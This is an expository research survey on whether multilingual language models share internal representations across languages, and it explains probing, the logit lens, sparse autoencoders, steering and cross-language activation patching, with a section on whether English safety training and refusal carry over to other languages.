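# Testing whether multilingual language models route behaviours through shared or language-specific representations

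## How a language model handles several languages, and what sharing would mean

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that reads and writes text in many languages. It processes English, Thai and Swahili with the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than with a separate part built for each language. It might recall a fact or refuse a dangerous request through a shared representation, an internal state that has the same form and the same effect on the output whatever the input language. Or it might rely on language-specific representations, which have their effect only for one language or a group of languages. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how the model gets from a request to an answer.

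### One request through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of similar layers. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta that Martins and Dunn (2026) used in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, has 16 layers. It officially supports eight languages, including English and Thai, so it suits an example such as the request "Name the capital of Japan:" and its Thai counterpart, "บอกชื่อเมืองหลวงของญี่ปุ่น:".

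First the text becomes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Thai does not put spaces between words, and the two versions of the request will usually come out as different numbers of tokens. Each token then becomes a vector, here a list of 2,048 numbers. These vectors are the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. In symbols:

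$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $j$, and $f_j$ is the function that layer $j$ computes. Each layer adds its result to the old vector instead of overwriting it, so something an early layer wrote can still be there many layers later. But a later component can cancel it by adding the opposite, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites evidence of components in a small model that do this. The function $f_j$ takes in only position $i$ and the positions before it, so information cannot flow from later positions to earlier ones.

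The last token position, the colon in this example, is therefore the only one whose vector can depend on the whole request. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) calls it the natural place to look for any computation that needs the full input. The model's output also comes from this position. After layer 16, a final matrix turns the vector there into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If the model answers correctly, "Tokyo" gets a high probability after the English request, and the first piece of "โตเกียว" gets one after the Thai request. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next.

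The two runs therefore differ in their input and output tokens. Whether they have anything in common in between is an empirical question, and the natural unit for testing it is a layer band, a group of consecutive layers treated as one site.

### The three-stage hypothesis

Training text varies enormously in quantity from one language to the next. English made up 89.70% of the training data for Llama 2, an older family of Meta models, according to Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*. German made up 0.17%. That is still 3.4 billion tokens, but it is about one five-hundredth of the English amount. Even EuroLLM, a model built for European languages, got half of its data in English for most of its training, around 6% each in Spanish and French, and around 1% each in Estonian and Finnish, as Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings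 Meet*, report. Languages at the top of such a list are high-resource languages; those with little text, and few tools for training and testing models, are low-resource. The label depends partly on the model. Dutch counts as high-resource in only one of the four models that Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) studied in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*

Models do better in languages with little training data than these proportions would suggest, and a popular explanation is that languages share most of the model's processing. On this hypothesis, early layers convert the request into a form that doesn't depend on its language, middle layers solve the task in a representation space that all languages share, and late layers turn the result into words of the output language. Given a question in Thai about the capital of Japan, the early layers would turn the Thai tokens into something like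 "capital, Japan", the middle layers would get from there to Tokyo, and the last few layers would produce the Thai spelling. A fact that the model learned from English text would then be available in Thai with little extra training.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, proposed a version with stages for understanding, task-solving and generation. Wendler and colleagues described an "input space", a "concept space" and an "output space". Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUAMAP*, located the stable middle stretch of one model, Qwen-3-32B, at layers 6 to 55. The staged account is still a hypothesis, and Körner and colleagues describe it as one that earlier work has proposed. Much of its support comes from observing that middle-layer states look similar across languages, which is weaker evidence than showing that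 the model depends on that similarity.

In at least one model, the middle layers probably retain some information about the input language. Martins and Dunn trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from internal states, to tell about 200 languages apart, and it did well at every layer of Llama 3.2 1B. They note that this does not rule out shared concepts in the same layers. A vector of 2,048 numbers can encode both the concept "Tokyo" and the fact that the input is in Thai.

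### The rivals

The most direct rival hypothesis is that each language has its own route. On this view, the Thai request stays in Thai-specific states from the first layer to the last, and the model has in effect learned the capital of Japan twice. Models certainly contain some language-specific machinery. Zhao and colleagues looked for neurons (single rows or columns of a parameter matrix) that mattered consistently for text in one language, and switched them off. These were about 0.13% of all neurons. In Vicuna, an open chat model, the average summarisation score over French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian fell from 26.6 to 0.37, while switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 26.7. This does not settle much about the middle of the network, because a model that can no longer take in or write French will fail to summarise French articles however it represents their content.

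Another rival hypothesis is that languages share a space centred on English. Schut and colleagues argue for this over a language-neutral space and a space that depends on the input language. As part of their evidence, they show that vectors derived from English sentences steered a model's non-English output towards a topic more effectively than vectors derived from the output language. If the space were neutral, the source language should have made little difference. In an English-centred space, content from other languages that maps poorly onto English would be distorted or lost.

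A model could be English-centred in more than one way. Zhao and colleagues suppose that it converts the request into English and reasons there. Wendler and colleagues favour the view that the middle layers represent abstract concepts that are closer to English words than to words in other languages, with no translation step. The central language may not have to be English. Zhao and colleagues found that Chinese had replaced English as the central language in a Llama variant adapted for Chinese, and Tamo and colleagues found no bias towards English in Bloom, another multilingual model. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports experiments on models retrained with different proportions of English, and describes shared representations with consistent internal circuits for equivalent queries. It is therefore safer to state the English-centred hypothesis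 in terms of a dominant training language, which is usually English.

The remaining possibility is that the degree of sharing varies by behaviour. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) argue that because earlier work had found both sharing and separation, the useful question is when models share machinery. They examined which components a model uses to make a verb agree with its subject in 29 languages. The components overlapped more among languages that mark agreement with verb endings than with languages that don't. English fell in between, and moved closer to the first group when the verb needs an ending, as in "she walks". *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports a less mixed result, with shared mechanisms for all three grammatical phenomena tested across fifteen languages.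 But sharing can vary even within a sentence. Schut and colleagues found that nouns and verbs often passed through an English-like form on the way to the output, while in some of the models small grammatical words rarely did.

The mixed position is the hardest of these to refute, but this is a weakness, because almost any result is compatible with it. If sharing does vary by behaviour, showing that a model shares its knowledge of capital cities across languages is poor evidence about how it refuses harmful requests.

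Models often succeed in one language and fail in another, but this pattern alone cannot show which hypothesis is right. Sun, Huang and colleagues note in *Bridging the Language Gap* that models can answer a question in English that requires chaining several facts, then fail the same question in another language. They ask whether the facts are missing or just inaccessible. Suppose a model answers Tokyo in English but names a wrong city in Thai. If the languages use separate routes, the Thai route may never have acquired the fact. If they share an English-centred space, the model may have mapped the Thai request into it badly. If they share a common space that works well, the model may have reached Tokyo but failed to express it in Thai, which is the kind of failure that *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) proposes as a cause of poor multilingual output. Because all three explanations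 predict the same wrong answer, distinguishing them requires examining the model's intermediate states, and preferably intervening on them.

### What "passes through a shared band" claims

Researchers often say that a behaviour passes through a shared band of layers. This statement combines three claims. Some of them can be true while others are false, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

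First, the middle-layer activations at the last token position must encode whether the request asks for the capital of Japan or of South Korea, both when the request is in Thai and when it is in English. We can check this with a probe.

The information must also have the same form in both languages. This is a stronger claim, as an invented example shows. In the example, the state in the band is only two numbers long.

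| Request | Same form | Different forms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan, in English | (5, 1) | (5, 0) |
| South Korea, in English | (−5, 1) | (−5, 0) |
| Japan, in Thai | (5, −1) | (0, 5) |
| South Korea, in Thai | (−5, −1) | (0, −5) |

In the middle column, the first number represents the country and the second represents the language. In the right-hand column, the first number represents the country for English requests and the second represents it for Thai requests. A probe trained and tested on the same language is perfect in both columns. So is a probe trained on both languages together, because in the right-hand column it can add the two numbers. Only a probe trained on English and tested on Thai performs differently in the two columns. It works in the middle column but fails in the right-hand one, where it reads only zeros.

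Representations can have the "same form" without being identical. The English and Thai vectors in the middle column differ enough for a classifier to identify the language without error, but the code for the country is the same in both. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) write this possibility as the sum of a concept part and a language part, which can vary independently. Their alternative is that the concept and the language are entangled, so that changing one changes the other. Because vectors can share a concept part and still differ by language, the language-identification result of Martins and Dunn and the three-stage hypothesis can both be right.

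Finally, the model has to use the information to produce the behaviour. A state can hold Tokyo in a form common to English and Thai while the Thai answer comes from somewhere else, such as earlier token positions that a later layer reads directly. This can happen even when a classifier can read the information from the state almost perfectly. Martins and Dunn's classifier almost never missed Thai, possibly just because Thai was the only language in their data written in Thai script, and its score doesn't show what the network does with the fact that a text is Thai.

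Showing that the model uses a state requires an intervention. In the Thai request about Japan, a researcher can replace the state in the band with the one from a request about South Korea and let the run finish. If the later layers rely on that state, the answer should move from "โตเกียว" (Tokyo) towards "โซล" (Seoul). If the answer stays at Tokyo, the band held information that the model did not need to get from there. This method is called activation patching. When the replacement state comes from an English run, it tests form and use together, since an English state can work in a Thai run only if the later layers can use it. Dumas and colleagues argue for such tests because probes, similarity measures, and the logit lens (decoding a middle layer's state as if it were the last layer's) offer insight into the states but are not causal.

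The claim about use also has to hold for each language. A model could depend on the band fully for English but only partly for Thai, and an experiment run only in English would not reveal the difference.

### Why sharing matters for safety

Developers give a model safety training after its main training, partly to make it refuse harmful requests. Researchers generally assume that most of this safety training is in English. Exact proportions are hard to find, and the dominance of English in general training text supports the assumption only indirectly.

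The internal route a model uses may affect whether safety training in one language works in another. Suppose English safety training ties refusal to an internal state that marks a request as harmful. If a harmful request in Thai produces the same state, and the same later layers act on it, the model should refuse in Thai too, even if it never saw a Thai example of refusal. If Thai requests take a separate route, the English training gives no such reason to expect refusal, and any safety in Thai has to come from another source. Gidi and colleagues make the general point that alignment methods developed in one language may transfer where the circuitry is shared and may fail where it is not.

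Dumas and colleagues point to earlier observations that safety training on English data alone generalises to other languages, and note that language-neutral representations would explain this. That explanation still needs its own test, and a model whose training generalises could still refuse less reliably in Thai than in English. For shared representations to justify confidence in a Thai refusal, those representations would have to encode the harmfulness of the request in the form that English training acted on, and feed the decision to refuse. Cross-language patching tests examine this, first with ordinary behaviours, where a right answer is easy to recognise, and then with refusal itself.

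## Finding the layers where languages converge

Qwen-3-32B has 64 layers and a prompt can have hundreds of token positions, so a researcher could try a cross-language patch in thousands of places and report whichever worked best, though some would look good by luck. It is safer to choose a candidate band of layers first, by observing the model without intervening on it, using prompts that will not appear in the patching experiment.

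### Comparing translations with unrelated sentences

The simplest measurement is to run a sentence and its translation through the model and compare their vectors at each layer. The two versions rarely have the same number of tokens, so researchers usually average each sentence's vectors over its tokens, then compute the cosine similarity of the two averages. This is 1 if the averages point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. High similarity over consecutive layers suggests that the languages converge there.

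Tamo and colleagues compared how models represent multiple-choice questions in English and five other languages. In layers 6 to 55 of Qwen-3-32B, similarity to English was near 0.99 for Spanish and French, 0.95 to 0.97 for Arabic and Japanese, and just under 0.9 for Hindi. In Bloom, it was 0.97 to 0.99 in the middle layers, then fell to as low as 0.36 for Arabic in the last few. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Lopo, Habibi and colleagues, 2025) found the same rise and fall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much smaller model.

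A cosine similarity of 0.95 means little by itself, because states in the same layer often have a large component in common, whatever the text is about. Suppose we add a constant third number, 20, to each state in the earlier invented example of Japan and South Korea. The English request about Japan becomes (5, 1, 20) and its Thai translation becomes (5, −1, 20), and their similarity is 0.995. But the Thai request about South Korea, (−5, −1, 20), still has a similarity of 0.88 to the English request about Japan.

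The remedy is to subtract a baseline from unrelated sentences. For layer $\ell$, with $N$ English sentences and their translations:

$$g_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \cos\left(e_n, t_n\right) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \cos\left(e_n, t_{\pi(n)}\right)$$

Here $e_n$ is the vector for English sentence $n$, $t_n$ is the vector for its translation, and $\pi$ shuffles the translations so that each English sentence is paired with the translation of a different one. A large $g_\ell$ is evidence of shared content. A high first term alone is not, even if it rises and falls across layers, because the common component can also grow and shrink. The main text of *LINGUAMAP* gives no unrelated-sentence baseline, which would be especially useful there because two unrelated questions in the same prompt template share an instruction and a layout.

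Averaging over positions is also a problem, because a patch at the last token replaces a single vector, which may behave quite differently from the sentence average. If the patch will go at the last token, similarity should be measured there.

Even well-measured similarity may not predict much about behaviour. Lopo and colleagues tested whether performance transferred better between languages with more similar states. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the correlation averaged only 0.16 across four benchmarks and was negative on one. They suggest that testing the model with just a few examples may have weakened the relationship.

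### Decoding the middle layers into words

The logit lens gives a more vivid picture. It applies the model's output matrix $U$ early, to the vector from layer $j$ at the last position $n$:

$$P^{(j)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(U h_n^{(j)}\right)$$

If prompts in different languages decode to the same word in some layer, that suggests convergence.

Wendler and colleagues used this method in 2024 to look for English inside Llama 2. They showed the model four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word to translate, such as "fleur" ("花" in Chinese, "flower" in English). They used only Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English equivalents, so they could read off the probability of both. In the first half of the layers, the distribution was close to uniform over the vocabulary. Around the middle, the probability of "flower" rose sharply. It then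 declined while the probability of "花" grew, overtook it and jumped in the last five layers.

English rose even though the prompt never asked for it. This held for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and also when the model had to fill in a missing word in a Chinese sentence. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, Chinese rose alongside English.

The logit lens decodes middle layers with a matrix made for the last layer, so a layer can represent a flower in a form that decodes to nothing recognisable. The lack of recognisable words in the first half of Llama 2 is therefore weak evidence that meaning is absent there. When "flower" appears, it may just be the nearest word to an abstract concept, the reading Wendler and colleagues prefer. A variant called the tuned lens trains an extra map for each layer so that its decoding matches the model's final output. Wendler and colleagues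 avoided it because the final output here is Chinese, and a map trained to produce Chinese could hide an English-like state.

Later work found that the step from English to the output language can include romanised text, in which words from other scripts are spelled in Latin letters. Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) reported in *RomanLens* that when Llama 2 translated the French "porte" (door) into Hindi, pieces of "darwaza" in Latin letters appeared intermittently in layers 20 to 29, before the Hindi script. They counted a romanised piece as present if its probability exceeded 0.1, and found such pieces in six of the seven languages they measured (all except Chinese), mostly in the last six or seven layers.

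Saji and colleagues describe romanisation as a bridge between concepts and native script, but the model doesn't seem to use it often. At any given layer of Gemma 2 9B, romanised pieces met the threshold in at most about 1% of cases for the first token of a word in most languages, and in up to about 20% for the last token. Some models also split non-Latin characters into single bytes, which the lens can't show in readable form. The chosen band should end well before the last layers, because the model may already be working out a spelling there before the target script appears.

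Tamo and colleagues (ICLR 2026) combined the logit lens with a measure of similarity between languages. They decoded whole answers at each layer and ran a language identifier on the words. In Qwen-3-32B, English was the most common language until about layer 55, where similarity between languages also began to fall. They used this agreement to mark the start of language-specific output, which gave three phases, consistent with the three-stage hypothesis.

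Bloom has the same three phases by similarity, but in the lens results English stayed below 0.1 throughout. The language of the prompt was prominent in early layers, faded in the middle and recovered after layer 20. If Bloom's high similarity reflects shared meaning, then languages can converge without their states looking English. The fading in the middle layers is hard to interpret, though, because the language identifier always divides its probability among the languages it covers, so it assigns a language even to a meaningless string.

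Tamo and colleagues also retrained parts of Qwen-3-32B, which gives stronger evidence about the late layers than decoding them does. Before retraining, when given English instructions with a question in another language, the model answered in the question's language only 8% of the time. Training just the last two layers raised this to over 99% and raised accuracy from 61% to 74%. Training randomly chosen layers also fixed the language, but accuracy fell below 2%. Changing the end of the network is therefore enough to correct the output language, but this doesn't show what form the content had in earlier layers.

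### Language identity at every depth

The language probes that Martins and Dunn trained on Llama 3.2 1B did almost as well in the middle layers as at the start. Their macro-F1, an average over languages in which 1 is perfect, was 0.91 at the first layer and never dropped below 0.88. This is evidence against the middle layers being neutral between languages, because a language probe should do badly in neutral layers.

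Differences in script cannot explain all of this. At layer 8 the probe scored 0.97 for Spanish and 0.94 for Portuguese, which share an alphabet and much of their vocabulary. In another experiment, Martins and Dunn took sentences that are valid in both languages, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana", and put a French sentence in front of each. They measured only the vectors of the original sentence, which moved towards the French average, and moved further in the middle layers than in the first and last. Language information from the context had reached words that contained no sign of French.

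Martins and Dunn conclude that language is a major factor organising the states at every layer. Part of their evidence is that even at layer 8, about 99% of Spanish, Portuguese and French sentences were nearest to the average vector of their own language, but this is weaker evidence than it seems.

The two-number version of the Japan example shows why. The English states are (5, 1) and (−5, 1), and the Thai states are (5, −1) and (−5, −1). Averaging cancels the country, so the English average is (0, 1) and the Thai average is (0, −1). The English request about Japan is at distance 5 from the English average and about 5.4 from the Thai one. All four requests are nearest to the average of their own language, although the country accounts for 25 times as much of the variance as the language does. But if we ask which individual request is closest to the English one about Japan, the answer is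 its Thai translation, at distance 2. The English request about South Korea is at distance 10. (Cosine distance, which Martins and Dunn used, gives the same ordering.)

A linear probe resembles the comparison with averages. It can pick out a small language component and ignore everything else. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a sentence by the languages of the sentences closest to it, so it does well only if language has a large effect on overall distance. Lopo and colleagues ran both on Qwen2.5-0.5B, with these F1 scores out of 100 for identifying the language:

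| Layer | Similarity of translations | Linear probe | Nearest neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.591 | 94.2 | 83.7 |
| Middle | 0.922 | 91.8 | 55.3 |
| Last | 0.375 | 92.5 | 71.7 |

In the middle layer, where translations are most similar, the neighbour score drops by more than a third while the linear probe's result hardly changes. This is what we would expect if a sentence's position depended more on its meaning, and its language had become a smaller component that is still easy to read. Layers like this can represent meaning in a way that is shared across languages and still encode which language a sentence is in. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on Llama 3.2 1B, so it's unclear whether its middle layers are like this too.

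A language probe may still succeed on a model trained to remove language differences. Lopo and colleagues also tested LaBSE, which is explicitly trained to push translations towards the same vector in the last layer. In that layer, the neighbour score fell to 3.9, but the linear probe still scored 70.9. High language-probe accuracy is therefore poor evidence against a shared band. A probe for content, trained in one language and tested in another, is more relevant.

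### Counting shared features

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to look at the components more directly. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. One feature might be active on text about capital cities and another on Thai text. To measure sharing at a layer, we can list the features active on a sentence and on its translation, and divide the number on both lists by the number on either:

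$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If an English request activates 60 features, its Thai translation activates 50, and they share 30, the overlap is 30 of 80 distinct features, or 0.38. Overlap needs the same baseline as similarity. If an unrelated Thai request also activates 50 features and shares 25 with the English one, its overlap is 25/85, or 0.29, so most of the apparent sharing has nothing to do with capitals. It may come from features for punctuation or the start of a text.

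Evidence of this kind is scarcer. *Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations* analyses Gemma 2 2B in English, French, German, Arabic and Chinese. The middle layers had some features shared across languages and others specific to each of the five. This fits well with the idea that these layers represent meaning and language together. But shared features dominated the early layers, where we would expect the most language-specific processing under the three-stage hypothesis. Shared features for things like punctuation might explain the discrepancy, or the hypothesis might be wrong about this model.

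Low overlap can also mislead. The same study attributes Arabic's weaker performance on one task partly to sparse feature activation and to Arabic words being split into many tokens. Either could reduce the overlap even if the model represents the meaning in the same way. The dictionary may also contain two nearly identical features, one active for each language. These would be counted as entirely different, although they might affect later layers in much the same way.

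### Settling on a band

A reasonable candidate is a run of layers where, at the position to be patched, activations for translations of the same sentence are much more similar than activations for unrelated sentences. The run should end before the logit lens starts to show tokens in the output language or its romanised spelling. A drop in the language probe's accuracy across these layers would support the choice but isn't necessary.

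For Qwen-3-32B, the published measurements would allow any band between layers 6 and 55. That range covers 50 of the 64 layers, so finding that a behaviour passes through it would tell us little. A useful test needs a narrower band, chosen in advance, along with an early and a late band for comparison.

### Information that is readable but unused

All of these measurements describe what an outside observer can extract from a state, not what the later layers use. Language identity is a good place to see the difference, because it is so easy to read. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested whether it also controls the output. For each layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, which has 24, Srivastav took states from 20,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences and computed the main directions along which they vary. The one that best separated the two languages became that layer's language axis,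 a unit vector $d$. Steering then adds a multiple of it to the state:

$$h' = h + \alpha \, \Delta \, d$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average displacement from one language to the other along the axis, and $\alpha$ is the strength. At $\alpha = 1$, an average English state moves to where an average Chinese state lies on that axis.

With English prompts and no steering, the model produced no Chinese. Steering at layer 18 with $\alpha = 5$, five times the natural distance, made 99.4% of the characters Chinese. A random vector of the same length produced only 2.7%, so disturbance alone cannot explain the switch. Such a large intervention shows that later layers can respond to the axis, but not necessarily that they rely on it in an ordinary run.

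Srivastav also removed the language component by setting each state's position on the axis to the average over both languages. With Chinese prompts, 89.0% of the output characters were Chinese, both before the removal and after it was done at an early or middle layer. Removing the component at layer 24, the last, cut this to 17.6%, and the model mostly switched to English. Srivastav relies on earlier work for the claim that language can be read from the states, and reports no probe accuracies for these models. But the removed component was the one that best separated the languages at each layer, and the output did not depend on it in the early and middle layers.

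This doesn't prove that the middle layers' language information is useless. Language may occupy several directions, as Srivastav suggests, and later layers could recover it from the ones that remain. Lopo and colleagues added a language vector at the middle layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which raised a line-by-line measure of whether the model wrote in the requested language from 20% to 85%. Giving the model five examples raised it to only 51%. Unlike probing, adding a component tests whether it can change the output, and removing it tests whether the model needs it.

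In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) estimated directions for 28 pairs of European languages in three models. The directions were largely separable, with more overlap between related languages. Adding them shifted the odds of individual next tokens as expected, but gave only limited control over the generated text. Marinov and colleagues did not track these directions across layers, so their results don't help locate a band of layers where languages converge.

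Srivastav also concludes that language and refusal are independent and that safety training in English inherently generalises to other languages, but the evidence for this is weak. The paper's refusal example is Llama 3.2 1B's response to a harmless Spanish sentence about mice that used to be diabetic. Steering towards English at layer 5 produced an English refusal, but steering at layer 9 produced an ordinary reply. The experiment was also designed to test how steering affects the response's language, and testing refusal would require varying the harmfulness of the request.

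## Building a cross-language patch

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs of the model. The researcher stores the internal states from a run on the donor prompt, records the normal output from a run on the recipient prompt, and then repeats the recipient run with one of its states replaced by the stored donor state. If the donor prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", the recipient prompt is "The Colosseum is in", and the patched run outputs "Paris", then the copied state matters for the answer. A cross-language patch follows the same steps, but using two languages complicates almost all of them.

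### Writing the prompts

A patch can only reveal differences between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a prompt about the Colosseum. Copying states from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while copying them from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt shows where it stores the language.

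To test for sharing, we should choose a donor that differs from the recipient in both content and language. For example, we could patch a state from an English request about South Korea into the Thai request about Japan. If the donor were also about Japan, we would expect the model to answer Tokyo whether or not the patch had any effect.

A donor run with the same content is useful when the recipient run fails. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, picked sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied a state from the good run into the bad one. If the translation improves, the cause could be the sentence's content or something generic, such as a signal about which language to write in. Telling these apart requires more donors, with the wrong content or no content.

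The two prompts should otherwise be as alike as possible, with the same template and number of worked examples. Both should also be real text. An older method makes one of the prompts by adding random noise to the vectors of its key words. Zhang and Nanda found that in GPT-2 XL, adding noise made the most important layers stand out two to five times as strongly as replacing the key words with similar ones. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never normally enters, and recommend replacing words instead.

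### Choosing the token position

Zhang and Nanda replace words with others of the same token length, so that every position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. This is rarely possible across languages. "Japan" may be a single token while "ญี่ปุ่น" is several, which shifts everything after the country to a different position. Copying states by position number could put the state for "Japan" on the first fragment of the Thai word, or on part of the word for "capital".

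Differences in word order also complicate patching. In "the capital of Japan", the model has already processed "capital" when it reaches the country. In the Japanese "日本の首都", the country comes first, so the state there can't contain anything about capitals. A patch from Japanese into English at that position might fail only because of this difference.

Two positions are fairly easy to match. One is the last token of the prompt, if the template fixes it. Qian and Scherrer ended their translation prompts with the name of the output language and a colon, and their multiple-choice prompts with "Answer:". The colon has the same role in every prompt, which they say makes copying its state meaningful. Because it comes last, its state can also include information from the whole request. But that state mixes content with instructions about the output, so patching it can change several things at once.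 A patch with no effect is hard to interpret because, as Qian and Scherrer point out, the information may have reached the output through other positions.

The alternative is the last token of the key word, the first position where the model has processed the whole word. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) uses the last token of a country's name when copying states between separate models for different languages. This position is better for finding the content of one word, but patching it leaves some of the recipient's content unchanged. If the Thai name for Japan takes four tokens, the first three keep their original states, and later positions can attend to them.

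Körner and colleagues saw signs of such leftovers in EuroLLM. They patched a new word into a translation prompt, using a donor with the same language pair, and compared the result with asking the model to translate that word directly. The patched run did no better and sometimes worse, which suggests that the patch had not entirely overwritten the original word.

### Choosing the layers

At the last prompt token, patching several layers in one run gives the same next-token prediction as patching only the last of those layers. Suppose we patch layers 10 to 14. The replacement at layer 14 overwrites the effects of the earlier replacements at that position, and those effects can't reach other positions in the prompt because information only flows from earlier tokens to later ones. A researcher can therefore test a band of layers by patching each one in a separate run. Qian and Scherrer did this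 for 18 of the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B, after trying every layer on one pair of translation directions.

At the key word, it can make sense to patch a layer and all those after it. Later positions may attend to the word's state at several layers, so if only one layer is patched, they could already have picked up some of the original content from earlier layers. The layers above would also keep updating the copied state with information from the recipient's prompt. Patching every later layer prevents this updating but is less precise. If patching from layer 10 onwards changes the answer, the donor's states from layers 11 and above may be responsible, with layer 10 contributing nothing. Testing a band of layers at this position therefore requires patching only those layers, although the effect may be weaker.

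Patching late layers requires particular caution. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a state from layer $N$ contains the results of all the donor run's earlier layers. Near the end of the network, the state at the last token almost fully encodes the answer, so copying it will produce the donor's answer even if the languages share no representations.

### Replacing the state or adding to it

Let $R$ be the recipient prompt and $D$ the donor prompt. Replacement at layer $j$ sets

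$$h_i^{(j)}(R) \leftarrow h_{i'}^{(j)}(D)$$

where $i$ and $i'$ are the matched positions in the two prompts. The additive version shifts the recipient's state instead, as in Srivastav's steering experiments:

$$h_i^{(j)}(R) \leftarrow h_i^{(j)}(R) + \alpha\,\delta^{(j)}$$

Here $\delta^{(j)}$ is a difference between two average states, and $\alpha$ is again the strength, which Qian and Scherrer normally set to 1.

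The invented two-number states from earlier show how replacement and the additive patch differ. If the languages share a form, the Thai request about Japan has the state (5, −1) and the English request about South Korea has (−5, 1). Replacing the Thai state with the English one changes both the country and the language component, so the model might answer "Seoul" in English. For the additive patch, we subtract the English state for Japan from the English state for South Korea, which gives (−10, 0). Adding this to the Thai state for Japan gives (−5, −1), which is the Thai state for South Korea.

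If each language has its own form, the Thai request about Japan is (0, 5) and the English state for South Korea is (−5, 0). When the request is in Thai, later layers read the country from the second number. Replacing the Thai state with the English one sets that number to zero, so the model may stop answering Tokyo without answering Seoul. The additive patch gives (−10, 5), which still means Japan. A patch is therefore evidence of sharing only if the donor's answer appears, and losing the original answer is not enough.

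Replacement is the better first test because it doesn't assume that the relevant information lies along one direction. Addition is useful when replacement changes the output language along with the content, or when we want to know whether a single direction is enough.

### Finishing the run and measuring the output

After the patch, the remaining layers run as usual and produce scores for the next token. If the model writes more than one token, we must decide whether to patch again at each step. Qian and Scherrer patched only at the first step, so any lasting change must come from that one patch. A single patch can still affect the whole answer because the model keeps intermediate results for positions it has already processed.

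The easiest measure to compute is the probability of the answer's first token. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which is one answer's score minus the other's before the softmax, partly because probabilities can miss components that lower the right answer's score. A probability near zero can barely fall further, even if the answer's score drops a lot.

First tokens can also be misleading because different answers can share one. In Thai, "โตเกียว" (Tokyo) and "โซล" (Seoul) both begin with the vowel sign "โ", so they have the same first token if a model's vocabulary splits it off. Körner and colleagues give an English example, "organ" and "organizer", and let the model write the whole word before scoring it. Scoring whole answers is safer but takes much more compute. In Qian and Scherrer's experiments on Gemma 3 4B, a typical pair of translation directions took 25 GPU-hours, while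 a multiple-choice comparison took less than one because they only had to read the scores of four option letters.

To compare patches, we can express each result as recovery, the share of the gap between the two normal runs that the patch closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_R}{m_D - m_R}$$

Here $m$ is the chosen measure, $m_R$ is its value in the unpatched recipient run and $m_D$ is its value in the unpatched donor run. Zhang and Nanda normalise the logit difference this way. A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change $m$, and 1 means it brought $m$ to the donor's value.

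This works across languages only if the measure means the same thing in both. Option letters qualify, but the score of "โซล" minus the score of "โตเกียว" does not, because the model would probably not favour either Thai word in an English run. For that measure, we can take $m_D$ from a Thai request about South Korea instead. If the difference is −6 for the Thai request about Japan, 4 for the one about South Korea and 1.5 after the patch, recovery is 7.5/10, or 0.75. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* uses a similar reference, a patch within the recipient's language, as a ceiling for the cross-language patches.

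Its main measure is much more lenient. It counts a patch as successful if the donor's answer becomes any more likely, so going from one in a million to two in a million would count. The measure can detect a weak but consistent effect, though it doesn't show that the model would give the donor's answer.

### Which language should donate

Copying a state from English into Thai and copying one from Thai into English test different things. If an English state about South Korea makes a Thai run answer "โซล", the later layers can use the English form while answering in Thai, but this doesn't show that Thai requests normally produce that form. If a Thai state makes an English run answer "Seoul", that is evidence that Thai requests do normally produce it. The second result is more relevant to whether English safety training carries over to Thai, but ideally we would have both.

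When Körner and colleagues patched words into prompts with Chinese or Russian output, states averaged over other languages worked at least as well as English ones. English is therefore not necessarily the best donor, despite its large share of the training data.

When one run succeeds and the other fails, the direction also determines whether we learn what is sufficient or what is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are not mirror images. With a factual question that the model sometimes gets wrong, there are four cases:

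| Donor | Recipient | What a large effect suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English, right | Thai, wrong | The English state is sufficient to restore the answer in Thai |
| Thai, wrong | English, right | The English answer needs something that the Thai state lacks |
| Thai, right | English, wrong | The Thai state is sufficient to restore the answer in English |
| English, wrong | Thai, right | The Thai answer needs something that the English state lacks |

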